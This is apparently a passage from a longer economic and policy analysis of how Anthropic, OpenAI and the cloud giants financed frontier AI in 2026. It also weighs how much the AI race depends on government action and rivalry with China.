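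They borrow much of the rest. The Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts their share at 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024 (Stan, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, 2026). The Bank's figure may be lower because it counts only AI-related bonds. The lenders are not really betting on AI, since someone who buys an Alphabet bond can expect repayment from search advertising even if Gemini never makes a profit.

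OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business behind them, so they have raised money mostly by selling shares. Anthropic's $65 billion private round in May valued the company at $965 billion. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of about $852 billion. By October it was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI later lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

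Pejic believes this has caught OpenAI in a "down-round trap", in which it could go public only at a humiliating discount to its last private valuation. But he also calls the $1.25 trillion a target. If no one has yet paid that price, the relevant comparison is March's $852 billion valuation, and OpenAI could go public well below its target without selling shares for less than it did then.

State-owned funds supplied part of this money. 吕 reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and other funds from the United Arab Emirates discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI's new round. Singapore's GIC co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February. These funds still invest for a return, and the United States does not regard either country as a rival in AI. Abu Dhabi also wants to host data centers, so profit is probably not MGX's only motive.

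Anthropic's public offering in November was the largest on record. The company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and offered 980 million of them instead of 825 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Reports of the proceeds range from $79 billion to $119.5 billion because they count different parts of the deal. Anthropic (2026) announced a final count of 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy. At $83 each, all the shares sold came to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold some of them, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion, according to *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026).

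Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic therefore collected about $118 billion before fees. Pejic's figure of $107 billion seems to exclude the banks' option.

The new shareholders have little say over how Anthropic spends this money. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Shareholders who thought Anthropic was spending too much on research could sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but couldn't vote to stop it.

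Private lenders charge more than bond buyers. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The debt would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, though Anthropic would still owe the rent. If the chips lost too much of their value, Broadcom, which helps Google make them, would protect the lenders first in line for repayment.

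In October, 吕 described a chip financing for Anthropic in which Blackstone funds planned to lend $9 billion at a yield above 10 percent, or at least $900 million a year in interest. Lenders who ask for that much evidently see a real chance that they won't be fully repaid.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy

In November Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. But the payments run for almost two decades, and the next few years are the demanding part:

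| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 70 percent just to cover the second row, before the company pays any salaries. Revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so this is not an extreme bet, but it is still a bet because customers have made few commitments in return. In June, their contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to Kahn.

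At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a company that buys too little compute loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it considers possible. Anthropic had recently told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, and its commitments have since grown much larger. Either its pessimistic forecast has risen sharply, or it has become more willing to take risks.

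The largest published total for Anthropic's commitments is more than three times the smallest. The largest comes from Anthropic itself, and the smallest from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), due even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
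| $475 billion | Future purchases from cloud companies |
| $517 billion | Journalists' count of deals announced over eleven months, at their maximum value |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases, at most |
| $901 billion | All purchase and lease obligations |

*AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) takes the $517 billion figure from the news site The Information. The figure includes up to $45 billion for SpaceX, which rents Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either company can end that agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic is therefore bound to pay only about $4 billion under it at any given time. Even the minimum payments to the three cloud companies fall due only as they deliver the capacity, as Sean points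 out, so if a data center is delayed, the payments for it are too.

OpenAI's best-known total is a forecast. It expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. Anthropic's obligations over the same years come to $451.6 billion, so OpenAI plans to spend far more than Anthropic has so far agreed to. Commentators often conclude that Anthropic has committed more because they set OpenAI's forecast beside Anthropic's $900 billion total, as in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

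Altman's November 2025 figure was about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. If the newer forecast covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year, so OpenAI's plans have changed less than the totals suggest. Either rate is at least three times OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Its known contracts include $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services and a reported $300 billion over about five years for Oracle's. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't tell how much of this it would owe for capacity it didn't use.

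Binding data center contracts make a sudden halt less likely. Once a developer has to pay for a data center whether or not it uses the facility, training another model there adds little to its costs. In the condition sV + L > C, most of the development cost C is already committed, so a developer that had lost confidence in the next model might well train it anyway.

### When a supplier pays its own customer

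Financing is circular when a company invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the company's products. Amazon, for example, is both a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers.

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In April 2026 it agreed to provide up to $25 billion more, $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion as the companies reach certain milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

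inter.capital calls the $20 billion an investment in shares, while Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. If both are describing the same money, Amazon is lending Anthropic part of the money Anthropic needs to pay Amazon.

Suppose Anthropic spends the first $5 billion it receives from Amazon on Amazon's cloud, and the service costs Amazon $3 billion to provide. Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit. But it has paid out $8 billion and received $5 billion, so it has $3 billion less cash and owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares. If Anthropic prospers, Amazon has bought those shares cheaply and gained a customer. If Anthropic fails, the shares lose their value just as the orders stop, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk".

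The money circulating in this loop is small compared with what Anthropic earns elsewhere. Amazon's past and promised funding totals $33 billion, less than a third of the at least $110 billion Anthropic must pay Amazon. Most of the rest must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about as much as Amazon's past and promised funding combined.

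OpenAI depends more on investment from its suppliers. In February, it announced most of its $122 billion round, including pledges of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon made $35 billion of its pledge conditional, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years. Revenue from customers covers less than half of OpenAI's costs, so a supplier that stopped investing would be much harder to replace.

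The IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors, mainly the big cloud companies, provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt to AI businesses with weaker finances, and secured $1.4 trillion of future orders in return. News reports have put the size of circular financing at both $1.4 trillion, which counts those orders, and "just over $1 trillion." The lower figure, in EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026), apparently counts the money invested, about two-thirds of it debt.

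Circular deals, in which suppliers help finance their own customers, can keep spending high for some time after outside investors lose interest, because a supplier with unsold capacity has a reason to help a customer pay. Car companies also lend people money to buy their cars, but those buyers repay the loans from wages that don't depend on the car company's share price. An AI firm's ability to repay may depend on the same investor confidence that supports its supplier's share price.

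### What a $1.5 trillion valuation assumes

A developer can sell shares to fund its spending now because investors expect it to make profits later. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic raised $118 billion by selling about 8 percent of the company. If investors had valued it at $500 billion, raising the same sum would have required selling almost a quarter of the company, and the existing owners might have preferred to build fewer data centers.

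An investor who pays $1.5 trillion for a company expects later profits worth at least that much today. Suppose shareholders receive nothing for ten years because the company reinvests everything. In the eleventh year they receive a profit E, which then grows at a rate g forever. If they want a return of r a year, the company is now worth

V = E / ((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰).

If the discount rate r is 10 percent and long-run growth g is 4 percent, a company worth $1 trillion must earn about $156 billion in year eleven, and one worth $1.5 trillion must earn about $233 billion. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, earned roughly $180 billion after tax in the most recent year, judging by a comparison that 吕 cites.

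The next table shows how much depends on growth before then. It starts from Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion and assumes a 30 percent profit margin in year eleven.

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue in year 11 | Profit in year 11 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $505 billion | $152 billion | $0.97 trillion |
| 25% | $792 billion | $237 billion | $1.53 trillion |
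| 30% | $1,219 billion | $366 billion | $2.35 trillion |

Growth of 25 percent a year roughly justifies the price investors paid in November. If they had expected 28 percent, the company would have been worth about $2 trillion, as many people predicted before the sale. At 20 percent, it would be worth less than $1 trillion. No one can predict a young company's growth over eleven years to within a few percentage points, so modest news can change its value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

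Anthropic's share price rose from about $82 in late November to more than $110 on December 1. Pejic attributes the jump to the company's inclusion in a major stock index and to news about its models' success in breaking codes. Investors could learn little from either about profits in 2037.

The research firm New Constructs made a similar calculation and reached a gloomier conclusion. It said that to be worth $2 trillion, Anthropic would need an after-tax operating profit of $358 billion in 2035 on revenue of $3.6 trillion, more than the combined revenue of seven of the largest technology companies. The profit is close to the figures in the table. The revenue looks absurd mainly because New Constructs assumed a profit margin of about 10 percent. At a 30 percent margin, Anthropic would need $1.2 trillion of revenue, which is still an extraordinary amount for one company.

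Investors disagree about what Anthropic is worth largely because they disagree about its future margin, and so about how much of the value it creates it will capture. Someone who expects cheap copies to take most of that share should think the company badly overpriced, while someone who expects customers to stay loyal and leads to last could reasonably buy the stock.

### The falls of October and November

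Investors lost confidence in the autumn of 2026, but not for long enough to cut off funding. A fund that holds American semiconductor shares lost about 16 percent of its value between October 2 and October 20. The reasons 吕 lists include slowing revenue growth at the leading developers, more expensive financing and doubts about data center spending.

A second wave of selling followed the American midterm elections. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to almost 12 percent below its October 6 record (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). Voters had just rejected data centers in large numbers (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026), and the victorious Democrats seemed likely to regulate AI more strictly. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the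 American data center capacity expected in 2028 (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

In October, investors worried that customers might not pay enough for the compute, and in November that companies might not get permission to build it. The November fear hurts chipmakers, but it does not imply that demand for AI is weak. A developer that already had its data centers could even benefit, because new competitors would struggle to get any.

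Three weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that so many companies now own, lend to and buy from each other that trouble at one could spread to the rest. It also found that market swings had so far done limited damage elsewhere and that the British financial system had held up well.

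The most alarming number in coverage of the Bank of England's report was $4 trillion, the total of existing debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is the most these companies could owe, and the Bank did not predict that they would fail to pay it.

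### Is it a bubble?

The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said in October that investors were almost certainly in an AI bubble. He thinks the technology has some value, but that companies vary widely in their ability to use it to raise productivity, while investors have priced shares as if most of them will succeed. New Constructs' low estimate of Anthropic's value, $144 billion, is less than a tenth of the valuation investors accepted a few weeks later. The circular deals also make it harder to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from people who want to use AI.

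The usual reply is that developers still can't get enough compute. Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor, and paid extra for compute at short notice. A company with idle data centers would do neither. Anthropic also reported that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as before.

A shortage of compute is not by itself strong evidence of customer demand, because developers use much of their compute to train models. If investors give a developer $100 billion to spend on training, it will compete for chips whether or not anyone wants the finished model. A better test is whether customers' payments cover the cost of compute. Anthropic's customers pay enough to cover its compute, including what it uses for research. OpenAI does not cover its total costs, so investors fund a good part of its demand for chips. But Anthropic's revenue is not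 entirely safe, because some of its customers are young AI companies that are spending investors' money.

Both sides may be right, because compute could be scarce in 2026 and far too plentiful in 2030, when the data centers that companies are ordering now will be open. Telecom shareholders lost heavily in the 2001 collapse even though internet traffic kept growing. Whether investors have overpaid matters less for the race than whether they find out gradually, while revenue catches up, or all at once.

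### If the money stopped

Suppose that in early 2027 investors stop buying shares in AI companies and lenders stop financing chips and data centers. Existing contracts remain in force, and customer spending stays at its current level.

Google could continue frontier development without new money from investors and lenders. Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, enough to pay for research on Gemini but slightly less than it planned to invest in 2026, so it would have to build data centers more slowly. It might also lose orders from Anthropic, which owes it at least $121 billion over the coming years, and Google's shares in Anthropic would be worth much less. But Google would keep the data centers it had built to serve Anthropic and could use them to train its own models. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could also pay for frontier research out of their existing businesses,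 if their shareholders still thought it worthwhile.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the $118 billion it has just raised would last until early 2029. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute ran at about $23 billion a year, excluding a one-time donation charge. With another $71 billion due for compute, it would lose roughly $26 billion in the first year. Its compute obligations then average $117 billion a year, which would raise the annual loss to about $72 billion. If revenue instead doubled once and then stopped growing, Anthropic could meet its obligations through 2030 without new investors.

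Anthropic could also try to save money by doing less research. By Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026 and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, on revenue of $16.3 billion. (The research figure must include more than compute, since Anthropic's whole compute bill for the period was about $9 billion.) Xie Siyuan, an investor whom 吕 interviewed, argues that the leading developers would soon become very profitable if they all stopped trying to scale up their models.

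If Anthropic stopped its research while Google kept releasing better models, Anthropic would lose most of its customers within a year or so and still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments. Cutting research would therefore save less than Xie's argument suggests and cost more, and Anthropic would probably cut almost everything else first. Amazon and Google might agree to lower the payments, since they own shares in Anthropic and would struggle to find another customer that large.

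OpenAI would have to cut spending soonest. Its operating loss in the third quarter ran at about $44 billion a year. At that rate, the $122 billion from its March round would last less than three years even if OpenAI had received it all in cash, and the company plans to spend much more. To break even at its current revenue, it would have to cut its costs by more than half. It could limit free use of ChatGPT, but that would hardly be enough, so it would have to cut research too. It could also merge with a richer company, and Microsoft would be an obvious candidate.

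The first companies to fail would probably be the smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. In November the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, one of the largest, reached a record. But a bankrupt company's data centers would still be usable. Building one gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Parekh, whereas a year of electricity for it costs about $0.5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. Whoever bought the data center from the creditors would keep it running for almost any rent above its operating costs. Developers who still had money could then rent compute very cheaply, much as internet companies benefited from fiber-optic cables laid by companies that went bankrupt.

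That would be a one-time gain, and the chips would be out of date within a few years. Afterward, progress in computing power would depend on better chips. Epoch AI has estimated that AI hardware's performance per dollar rises by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would need more than five years to quadruple its compute. Anthropic's spending on compute recently quadrupled in one year.

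Frontier models would therefore keep improving after a funding collapse, but probably much more slowly, unless better methods made up for the missing compute. Developers can find such methods without buying more chips, and AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If these systems became good enough at it, a developer with a fixed stock of chips might still improve its models quickly. But testing new methods also takes compute, and no one yet knows how far AI systems could get without more of it.

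## How much of the present race rests on governments and rivalry with China?

Governments directly fund very little of the work on frontier models. They have more influence through rules on who may buy chips, where companies may build data centers and when a new model may go on sale. Some of these rules help American developers move faster and others hold them back, and officials cite China to justify many of both. Estimating G, the net effect of state rivalry on a developer's profits, requires estimating how much of the help and how much of the hindrance would disappear if the rivalry ended.

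### Government customers

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the military. That makes them closer partners than ordinary software sellers are, but they earn far more from private customers than from the military.

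The table compares public and private money. The source for the Pentagon's budget request is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. The source for capital spending is Chan (2026), the written testimony to a House committee in April by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most the Pentagon could pay under all four 2025 contracts | $0.8 billion |
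| The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours. The Pentagon probably spends more on these companies now than it did in 2025, but even $8 billion a year, ten times the combined limit of the four contracts, would be about 7 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue.

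Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of what a developer loses without military business. The dispute began early in 2026, and by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters. It also kept signing contracts for compute, which it would have been unlikely to do if it needed military money to stay in the race. But the Pentagon was a small customer, and everyone else continued to treat China as a rival, so the dispute doesn't show whether the race would continue without that rivalry.

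Military contractors depend on the rivalry much more than frontier AI firms do. Transformer reports that Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale AI, which prepares training data, won a $249 million deal in 2022. Neither company builds frontier models. The chief executives of both had warned about China while pressing for more military spending on AI.

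### Subsidies and taxes

Fear of China helped persuade Congress to subsidize chip factories. In 2022 it set aside $39 billion for them. The government later promised TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, $6.6 billion toward Arizona factories expected to cost more than $65 billion. These subsidies make the supply of chips less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but they don't go to AI developers, and TSMC would have plenty of buyers without them.

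Tax rules are worth more than the Pentagon contracts to the companies that build data centers. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, rather than over the normal six tax years. At the 21 percent federal tax rate and a discount rate of 8 percent, getting the deduction early saves a profitable company about $2.6 billion on $100 billion of servers. If $400 billion of the $650 billion in the table went to equipment, the rule would be worth roughly $10 billion, more than ten times the combined limit of the four Pentagon contracts.

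But the rule also applies to tractors and machine tools, so Congress would have no particular reason to repeal it if relations with China improved. State tax breaks for data centers don't depend on China either, because states offer them to compete with one another for investment. OpenAI benefits less directly than the cloud companies because it has no profits, and so no income tax to reduce.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a government-funded "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In 2026, private companies were still paying for nearly all AGI development.

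### Permits and electricity

American developers may run short of electricity before money. Chan cites a forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the 2024 figure. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so its data centers are less likely to have to wait for a grid connection. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to speed up approval of AI infrastructure and declared in the first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

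Food & Water Watch's *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026) argues that companies can dismiss any environmental review, or any question about water and electricity prices, as "helping China". Food & Water Watch is a campaign group, and its paper does not identify projects that would have failed without this appeal to China. Such appeals also have limited power to win permission, since voters turned against data centers in November 2026 after years of hearing them.

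A simple formula converts lost capacity into lost time. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of k each year and it loses a fraction x of what it expected to have, it falls behind schedule by

ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln k years.

UBS analysts thought construction pauses could put 30 percent of 2028 capacity at risk. With compute doubling every year, losing that much would delay developers by about six months. The end of the rivalry with China would probably reduce capacity by less, because states, towns and utilities make many of the decisions about construction and have their own reasons for them. If developers lost 10 percent of their planned capacity, which is a guess, they would reach each level of compute a little under two months late.

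### Lighter regulation

Light regulation is probably the most valuable thing developers get from the rivalry. The clearest case is an executive order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21, 2026. He pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

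The Next Web reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before a new model's release. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks developers to voluntarily submit certain models for review 30 days before release.

A 90-day wait for every American developer would have delayed their releases without putting any of them behind the others. Customers would have been using models about two months older than under a 30-day review. But research could have continued at nearly the same rate, because developers could still have used a finished model internally to help build the next one.

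Chinese developers, however, wouldn't have had to wait. If American models lead by six months, a 90-day delay halves that lead, at least for models on sale. A government that saw Chinese models as ordinary imports could require the same test of any model sold in the United States, which would answer most of the objection.

Senators of both parties have accepted the idea of a race. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman asked the same senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

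It is harder to say what laws governments would have passed without the rivalry with China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them. The China argument may have helped to defeat the bill, or Newsom might have vetoed it anyway.

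### National purpose as a selling point

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to reporting by The New Yorker that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Private investors have sometimes been more receptive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterward he started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion. That sum is a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in November 2026. The fund mostly buys shares in energy companies, chipmakers and data centers, and its investors may also have wanted exposure to AI whatever happened in China.

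Nobody seems to have measured how much national purpose helps developers recruit. National purpose can also repel people. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were worried mainly about how fast their own employer was moving.

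### How the China argument reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, said that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook.

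The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, collects many cases like this in *US-China AI Race* (2023). In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing several antitrust bills as threats to national security. Twelve former security officials then made similar claims in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The Biden administration did not fully accept this reasoning. AI Now notes that the administration's 2021 order on competition said tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to foreign ones.

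In these early cases, companies used the China argument to protect social networks, app stores and online shops. This was years before ChatGPT, so competition over frontier models cannot fully explain the argument.

In 2021, a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, endorsed the argument and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared, senior Biden officials began to worry that the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance. Transformer traces this idea partly to research groups such as RAND and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded several of them because of its concern about catastrophic risks.

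Under Trump, companies cited the same rivalry to ask for different things. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. According to the AI Now Institute, companies used to invoke the arms race mainly to resist regulation, and now also invoke it to seek industrial policy.

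Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the threat, usually ones that suit their business. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and says America "wins" by sharing its technology. Anthropic buys chips, competes with Chinese models and wants stricter export controls. At a September 2025 event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

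Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He also coauthored the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed. These connections don't make the history wrong, and the lobbying is well documented. However, the fact that a company profits from a warning doesn't make the warning false.

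### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chipmakers have lost the most. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. In May 2025, Nvidia said that restrictions on one chip that it had designed to comply with earlier rules would reduce its sales by about $8 billion in one quarter. The Trump administration later moved to allow some sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

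The export controls mostly benefit American developers. Chips are scarce, so those that Nvidia can't sell in China are available for data centers elsewhere. If the controls ended and Chinese buyers took 15 percent of the chips that American developers had expected to get, a developer whose compute was quadrupling every year would fall about six weeks behind schedule. But Chinese developers would also have the compute to build better models. American developers would then have a stronger reason to race, because they would risk losing more customers if they stopped improving their own models.

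In the long run, the controls may create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Chan says they turned China's chip program into a national priority. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, although each is well behind Nvidia's best.

### Government review of new models

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised not to burden AI companies, began controlling when they could release models. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and Anthropic withdrew all public access. It restored access to Fable at the end of the month after working with the government on security, according to Fortune (2026).

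On June 26, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that the June 2 order had explicitly declined to authorize mandatory licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

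The administration had still not published its review framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By then, Trump had put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The known delays lasted between twelve days and about two and a half weeks, too short to change whether a model was worth building. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it had to withdraw Fable. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models but doesn't name them, so there may have been longer delays. Unpredictability may deter investment more than delay does, because a developer that can't tell whether it will be allowed to sell a model has less reason to spend billions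 on training it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography. It also asked them to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA disputed such reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

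VandeHei says officials feared, among other things, that China would steal this research. Without a rival state, that fear would fade, but criminals would still want to read bank transfers, so the government would probably still ask for some restraint. The companies would lose little money by pausing the research, because customers don't pay them to break codes. They could keep training models that are good at mathematics, and those models would presumably get better at cryptography too.

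### Anthropic's case that the threat is real

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains why the company thinks democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and watch its citizens, and AI could replace the many people that large-scale repression now requires. China's military is buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese state would have had early access to a powerful tool for breaking into foreign computer systems.

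Anthropic wants the United States to close loopholes in its chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and promote American AI abroad. It believes these policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Each would also weaken Anthropic's competitors or help Anthropic find customers, which is a reason to check its evidence, though much of that evidence, such as China's use of surveillance in Xinjiang, also comes from many other sources.

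Anthropic also argues in the paper that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A long lead over China would therefore allow more care, but Anthropic's nearest competitors, OpenAI and Google, would still be close behind it even if every Chinese model were two years out of date.

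If Anthropic is right about the danger, governments have good reason to care who leads, but the danger may not be why companies invest. Anthropic itself attributes America's lead partly to a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing", which is a commercial explanation.

### Is China an independent competitor?

Anthropic and Chan put the best Chinese models at least several months behind American ones and give a shortage of compute as a main reason. Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. Chinese companies make up some of the difference with smuggled chips and data centers abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not their use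 over the internet.

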